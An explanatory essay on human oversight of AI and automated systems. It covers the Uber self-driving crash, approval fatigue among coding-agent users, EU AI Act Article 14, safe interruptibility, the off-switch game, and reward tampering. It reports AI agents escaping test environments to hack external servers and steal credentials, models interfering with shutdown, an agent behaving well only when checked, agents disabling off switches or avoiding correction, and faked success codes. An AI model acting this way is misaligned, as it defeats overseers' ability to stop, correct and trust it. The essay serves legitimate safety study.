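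Uber had its software hold back braking because the engineers worried about false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

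Uber had made the operator's job harder about five months earlier by going from two operators per car to one so that it could run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others.

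The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It ruled out fatigue and inexperience. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which may have made the job feel safer than it was.

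### What people do when they supervise AI agents

Many people now supervise coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users did so in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

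In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users have moved from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed, which would be a reasonable way to use limited attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of the increase may also be a side effect of giving up approvals, since users who have switched them off can't reject a bad action before it happens and can only interrupt.

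People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These reasons don't suggest that people were mainly looking for danger. A user can follow the work closely to correct it or keep it moving and still miss a command that deletes the wrong files. The figures come from a single company, which used its own model to classify the reasons.

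Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a prepared environment, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If a developer used such approvals as training data, an agent could learn that dangerous requests are more likely to be approved late in a session.

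The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also have occurred because people who approve quickly got through more requests, and so made up more of those still being tested after 50. Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces most human approvals with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but the comparison doesn't include how often it or the testers blocked safe commands.

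Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of these requests in ordinary use. This figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which is more informative. They evidently do consider some of what they approve, although a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

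*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more. Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers.

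In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. Methods that learn from a supervisor not taking over face the same problem.

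Usage data from outside Anthropic are harder to interpret. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a post from a software analytics company, reports that people were active for at most 30 per cent of the time in 83 per cent of the longest turns, compared with 9 per cent of ordinary ones. But the same five minutes of typing takes up half of a ten-minute turn and only 6 per cent of a 90-minute one. The measure also can't distinguish stopping an agent from giving it more information.

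Users can be both complacent and watchful. They seem to watch whether the work is going as they intended, but give little thought to individual commands that are nearly always harmless. Teegavarapu and colleagues found something similar with robot arms, where people reacted more to stalled progress than to single bad actions. This kind of supervision may keep a task on course but offer little protection against a sudden, irreversible mistake.

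### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

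- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

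These duties cover most of the steps a supervisor has to complete, but Article 14 does not set a maximum reaction time or a minimum share of dangers that a supervisor must catch. A company could install a stop button and warn its staff about complacency, and still leave one person to watch for an event that happens every 22 hours. Whether that counts as effective oversight would depend on the risks and on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

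The duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 would probably not apply directly to either of the main examples above, because the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle rules and does not list ordinary coding agents as a high-risk use.

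### Which remedies help

One remedy is to show people fewer requests, each more likely to matter. In the earlier Blocker example, a threshold of 0.05 flagged 60 dangerous actions and 900 safe ones, while a threshold of 0.5 flagged 57 dangerous actions and 20 safe ones. Suppose a person reviews every flagged action and catches all 57 dangerous ones on the shorter list. The longer list is better only if the person misses fewer than three of its 60 dangerous actions, which would be hard for someone reading 960 requests. But any filter can also remove an alert that matters. Uber's one-second delay reduced false alarms, but it also left the operator without a warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

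Letting users write rules in advance to reduce later approval requests may not work well. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The users' own rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the agent's task than users did when deciding on each action, or than an automated reviewer did.

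When a system runs more slowly, its supervisor has more time for every step. After the crash, Uber limited its test cars to 40 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car takes 6.6 seconds to cover the 74 metres between the curve and the pedestrian, and needs about 7 metres to stop. An operator would therefore have had about six seconds to start braking, instead of 2.8. Uber also stopped holding back emergency braking, and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed.

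Delay helps with software too, but mainly before actions that nobody can undo. Interrupting an agent two seconds after it deletes a database is useless unless there is a backup. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its data appeared irreversible, so holding just those for review would take little time, provided the system can recognise them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy were requests for agents whose actions developers could limit, observe or reverse.

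Uber also introduced a break after two hours in the driver's seat and a limit of four hours per shift. Breaks and rotation address fatigue and fading attention, but neither would have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened after 39 minutes on public roads. A new camera system might have prevented the crash, because it sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. More than 23 minutes before the crash, the operator looked away for 26.5 seconds, so a supervisor would have had time to call her and stop the test.

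A second supervisor helps most when the two tend to miss different dangers. If each independently catches 60 per cent of dangers, together they catch 84 per cent. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Two people in a car may do better, partly because each can see when the other stops paying attention. The NTSB regarded the second operator as a useful safeguard for this reason and because two people are watching instead of one. But it did not measure how much a second operator reduces accidents, and two people can also distract each other.

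Practice events are staged dangers that test whether the supervisor responds. Uber's training already used motorised dummies on a closed course, where trainees had to watch for jaywalkers. But trainees knew they were being tested, so the exercise could teach them to recognise a danger without preparing them for hours in which nothing happens. Unannounced events during ordinary work would be closer to the real job, and holding one an hour would shorten the 22-hour wait to one in which a person can reasonably stay alert.

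Staged events would also show how often the supervisor catches dangers, which the record of takeovers cannot. A reliable estimate would require many of these events, and they must look real, or supervisors will learn to spot the test. For the campus robot, a developer could insert footage of a cyclist into the video feed and time the supervisor's response, then test the brakes separately on a closed track.

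## Stopping the agent, and whether it learns to avoid being stopped

A supervisor who presses the stop button in time prevents an accident, but an agent that is still learning may learn from the stop. If stops tend to reduce its reward, it can raise its return by avoiding situations where people stop it, or by disabling the button.

### How a stop becomes a lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so going out earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting. A robot that learns from these averages will stay inside, even though the reward function was correct and the person was right to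 step in.

The robot can learn this without a concept of shutdown. If it could also block the shutdown signal, doing so would restore the reward for outdoor trips to 1, so the same learning process would favour blocking the signal.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the data is not a reliable fix because it can introduce another bias. If a supervisor stops the campus robot whenever a crossing starts to go wrong, the remaining records include only the crossings that went well, so the road looks safer than it is. Pronovost and colleagues' lander experiments showed that recording each stop as the end of the task doesn't work either.

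### Learning as if no stop will come again

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. During a stop, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. In state s it therefore takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the policy the agent is learning, and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if the agent should stop, for example because someone has pressed the button, and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the agent obeys when I(s) is 1. An agent is safely interruptible if π still ends up as good as the best policy for the task without stops, which means the agent has learned neither to avoid stops nor to seek them.

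Q-learning already has this property, while Sarsa, another standard algorithm, does not. Both keep an estimate of each action's value, Q(s, a), and after each step they move it towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

The maximum is over all actions available in the next state s′, whereas a_next is the action the agent actually takes there, even if a stop forced it.

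Suppose the warehouse robot does one job per run, with a discount factor of 0.9. Once it is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning uses only the higher of these values, so stepping outside is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the shutdowns that occur half the time, so stepping outside is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. The Sarsa robot therefore stays inside, while the Q-learning robot keeps going out and people have to keep bringing it in from the rain.

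Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, changes one term in the target by replacing the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy π.

All this depends on how the computer records the stop. If it records that the robot tried to carry a box and earned 0, the estimated value of carrying drops to 0.5, and the Q-learning robot stays indoors too. Saunders and colleagues deliberately penalised blocked actions, because those were mistakes the agent should learn from. Going out to fetch boxes is not a mistake, so here the designer wants the agent to learn nothing from the stop.

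### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover environments where accidents can be irreversible. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades to zero. Stopping the agent can prevent it from trying some actions often enough. For example, if someone always stops a robot at the door, it never learns the value of going outside.

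Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some stops, but fewer over time. In one schedule, the exploration rate is c/√n and the chance of ignoring a stop is c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores 10 per cent of stops in a state after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000. With a smaller c′, the agent obeys more stops but learns more slowly about whatever people stop it from doing.

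Ignoring a few stops may be tolerable when the danger is rain, but not when the robot is rolling towards a cyclist. If the developer makes the robot obey every stop, the guarantee no longer covers situations the robot never reaches because it was stopped. That may be a good trade, since the robot shouldn't have to hit a cyclist to learn what happens.

Orseau and Armstrong also show that learning ability alone doesn't force an agent to resist being shut down, which addresses the more general worry that any sufficiently intelligent agent would. Their proof concerns an idealised learner that no one could build, able to do well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Even this learner can be made safely interruptible, though in a weaker, long-run average sense.

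They leave open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Planned stops are another gap, because an agent that plans as if no stop were coming has no reason to prepare for one. If the campus robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, for example, it should put its parcel somewhere safe beforehand.

### Which algorithms adapt to being overruled

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the question to every case where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, including blocks, overrides and damaged motors. They show that an algorithm's response to these changes is not determined by whether it learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy), as earlier researchers had suspected. Virtual Sarsa, their name for what is essentially Safe Sarsa,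 is on-policy but ignores changes to its actions, as Q-learning does. Ordinary Sarsa ignores changes to its current action but avoids states where it expects changes later. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, adapt fully to the changes.

In one experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, but 10 per cent of the time it gets the other option. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more in each case. Before a real attempt, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3 points. These rules give the average rewards in the table.

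| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would average 1.8. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to beat that by behaving well during the check and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, even though it earned the least, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

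Two further tests used small grids. In one, the agent could disable an off switch on its way to the goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replaced most of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore changes to their actions, so they left the switch alone but also drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the supervisor's stop as a change to the agent's action.

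The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, and found that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms, but they left a full explanation to future work. Developers commonly train language models with descendants of REINFORCE, so these results don't settle what such models would learn from being overruled.

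### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning about stops. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask instead when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot is designed to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure of its plan's value U to that human. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

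Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. A human who knows U and never errs allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting at once or switching off, which is worth 0, because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

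Take a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, the robot does better to wait when e < 1 − p, which means the human must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will wait only for a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

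If the human approves every plan, good or bad, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. Waiting can be worse than acting only if the human mistakenly stops good plans. A supervisor who approves almost everything, as many users of coding agents do, therefore gives this robot little reason to bypass the switch, but also does little to protect people from bad plans.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs more often when less is at stake. The human allows the robot's plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value to the human and a larger β means more mistakes. The robot's incentive to wait for the human's decision grows with its uncertainty about that value and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. If presses are random,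 they carry no information about the plan, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Designing a robot to be less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it stays deferential, makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

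### When the agent's model of human values is wrong

Suppose a robot is wrongly certain that its plan is worth +10, and a human would mistakenly block a good plan with probability e. The robot values acting at 10 and waiting for the human's decision at 10 − 10e, so it will bypass any human who ever makes mistakes. Making the robot uncertain doesn't necessarily solve this, because it may be uncertain about the wrong thing.

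*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming error that makes a robot disregard what a human tells it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that an error has flipped the sign, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky action to yield either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that action whatever the human tells it about θ. If θ is 1, the true result is −50. This has a 5 per cent chance of happening and contributes −2.5 to the average result, which would be negative even if every other case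 yielded the best possible outcome of 2.

An off switch that the robot can choose to disregard doesn't help, because the same faulty calculation tells it to carry on. Carey considers three repairs:

- Hard-coding the robot to obey a stop command works in this example. The human can then get an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the stop command isn't available, the faulty version takes it.
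- A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid the switch, but then even a robot with the correct reward shuts itself down and does no work.
- Paying the robot exactly what it would lose by stopping works if avoiding the switch costs it something. If avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain, the robot avoids it.

One reply, proposed by Milli and colleagues in 2017, is to have the robot test its own model first. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey answers that some errors would pass the test. For example, the campus robot's software might have a single label for "wait at the kerb" and "creep forward", and choosing it might always make the robot creep forward. During the trial, the supervisor keeps ordering the robot to wait, and its predictions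 look perfect. It then acts on its own judgement and creeps into the road.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers must represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly describes Carey's result as a failure that can arise when the uncertainty is badly specified. But Carey argues that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, so the switch shouldn't depend on the designers getting the uncertainty right. He would put the stop command in a small, separate module whose code engineers can verify. He thinks such a system could fit within the CIRL framework, but it would still need an incentive not to remove or evade the module, and his examples show that this is hard to arrange.

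A robot with a correct model can still misread the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if a person's action suits two goals equally well, an assistant may never become certain which goal the person has. For example, a supervisor might stop a robot at the kerb because she never wants it to cross, or only because she wants it to let a cyclist pass. The paper analyses a solution in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant takes this into account when interpreting them. This could clear up an ambiguous stop, but it wouldn't help a robot with a flipped sign.

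Researchers have also tested whether language models interfere with their own shutdown. Some models have, and researchers disagree about whether this reflects something like self-preservation or confusion over conflicting instructions.

### Halting a training run

People can also stop the training itself. The supervisors are then the staff and managers of an AI company, and a stop may last for weeks. A halted run produces no actions or rewards, so the learning algorithm cannot learn from the halt unless someone later adds it to the training data. The practical difficulties are noticing a problem and accepting the delay.

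In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

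| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents, and OpenAI asks whether it was affected too |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers an attack on its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that both attacks were the same incident |
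| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, an unreleased model that may have critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |

The account of the July discoveries comes from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack publicly.

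OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but the company had not applied its monitoring to all research runs that used tools. Outside scrutiny of the delay is limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the earlier warning signs that Axios describes or the week in which OpenAI traced the attack.

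OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses. The company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, even though Astra had not taken part in the attack.

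Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because it requires evidence to continue rather than to stop. But the two periods can add up to an hour, enough time for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 360 actions. The rule also doesn't help if the detectors miss the problem. Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

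OpenAI also said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run, but neither of its two posts gives a threshold. In the second, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. The post also describes a test with tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but the large runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of it, and further training could change the behaviour.

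Anthropic's pauses followed similar incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says that on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the internet access was deliberate.

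OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests of them, and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of the reinforcement learning has since resumed, but some high-risk environments are still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic told Axios that it used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test environments. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* dates the start of that move to early April, well before Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

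Both companies chose to pause and set their own terms for resuming. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown across the industry, which would mean that any one company lost less ground to competitors by stopping.

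Ending a pause also requires a way to tell whether the problem is gone. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, and is repairing or removing training environments that reward it. It still says that such misbehaviour is difficult to detect reliably before release.

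## How an agent can influence the people who train it

An agent can gain by avoiding the stop button, and also by changing the scores people give it. Suppose the campus robot's reward is the customer's rating of each delivery, from 0 to 10, entered on a screen in the robot's lid. The robot could raise its ratings in three ways without improving its deliveries. It could change the recorded reward, for example by jolting the screen so that it registers a 10. It could change what the customer sees, for example by setting down a crushed parcel with its undamaged side up. Or it could change what the customer wants, for example by arriving late so often that customers stop caring about punctuality.

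The robot could learn any of these behaviours without intending to deceive anyone, as it could learn to photograph only the good side of a parcel. If a bumpy stop makes a faulty screen register a 10, and smooth stops average 7, the learning algorithm will favour bumpy stops, because a 10 from a faulty screen counts the same as a 10 from a satisfied customer.

### Changing the recorded reward

Reward tampering is interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to do this. In these diagrams, arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The designer means the campus robot to earn reward through a chain of arrows from its action to the parcel's position to the reward. If the robot can also alter the program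 that calculates the reward, a second chain runs from its action to the program to the reward.

An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a causal chain from one of the agent's actions to its reward. If a designer removes every such chain through the reward program, the agent has no reason to tamper with the program, however capable it becomes. If a chain remains, the agent might gain by tampering, but the effect may be too weak to matter.

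Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where people want the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward program has one weight for diamonds and one for rocks, and at first it wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects the weights if the agent passes by, but the agent can also flip each weight between −1 and +1 by standing on a certain square. The table shows the best policy for each of five kinds of agent.

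| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward recorded at each step | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, expecting changes | Future results as today's program would score them, allowing for the effect of a changed program on its own later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Future results as today's program would score them, as if the program will never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
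| Direct learning | What the user intends, with corrections as evidence | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Collects diamonds |

An agent that uses its current reward program to score future outcomes no longer has a reason to flip the program's weights. It does have a reason to avoid correction if it expects the program to change, but not if it ignores future changes, for much the same reason that Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid being stopped. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its reward, while some versions of Sarsa may anticipate them.

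The last three agents behave well here, but each has a weakness. An agent that ignores changes can't prepare for them. A direct learner needs an accurate model of how corrections relate to what the user wants. If its model is wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction, as Carey's robot with the flipped sign did. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

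An agent can also feed the reward program false information without altering the program. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the program counts them as real. One proposed remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that plans ahead needs this estimate to be accurate, so it has to distinguish real diamonds from pictures. But the reward program must then interpret the estimate correctly, and in a neural network the estimate may be a long list of unlabelled numbers.

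These conclusions apply to idealised agents, and Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents of the time were incapable of serious tampering. Coding models have since come close to it. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, a model faked success codes, which gave the grader false information much as the taped pictures do. A developer can lock away or encrypt the reward program, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that such barriers will hold indefinitely as agents improve.

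### Choosing whom to ask

Some agents act on a reward function while they are still learning it from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Suppose success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward will ask the mother because her answer leads to the higher reward, whether or not banking is the right career.

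Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a history h. They call the process riggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R

depends on the agent's policy π. The outer sum is over histories and the inner one over reward functions. In the example, the average is the banker's reward if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

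A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother now reduces the child's reward by 1 point, whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1.

The researchers trained agents on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and the two parents, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. An ordinary learner accepts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and if it asks neither, its reward is an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers. A counterfactual learner pursues the career the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. The table gives each agent's average return, judged by the mother's answer.

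| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Return | Counterfactual learner | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then goes back for the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

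When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner doesn't ask, because it has learned from earlier runs that asking leads to a low reward. It therefore keeps the even mixture and counts the money as worth 5. A delivery robot that chose when to request a rating could similarly learn to ask only the customers who looked pleased.

The last case in the table isn't riggable, because each parent is equally likely to say "banker", but the agent still asks the wrong person because the father is closer. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive its reward when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so the process isn't riggable, but the program will do this because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

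They therefore propose a stricter condition, that the learning process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot alter that reward. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on.

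The designer then has to define this imaginary case in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that any process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. Freezing a reward model before training starts would also prevent the agent from steering it, but people could not then correct the model's mistakes, as happened with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent. Making a reward easier to repair during training gives the agent more opportunities to influence the repairs.

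### Changing what the person sees

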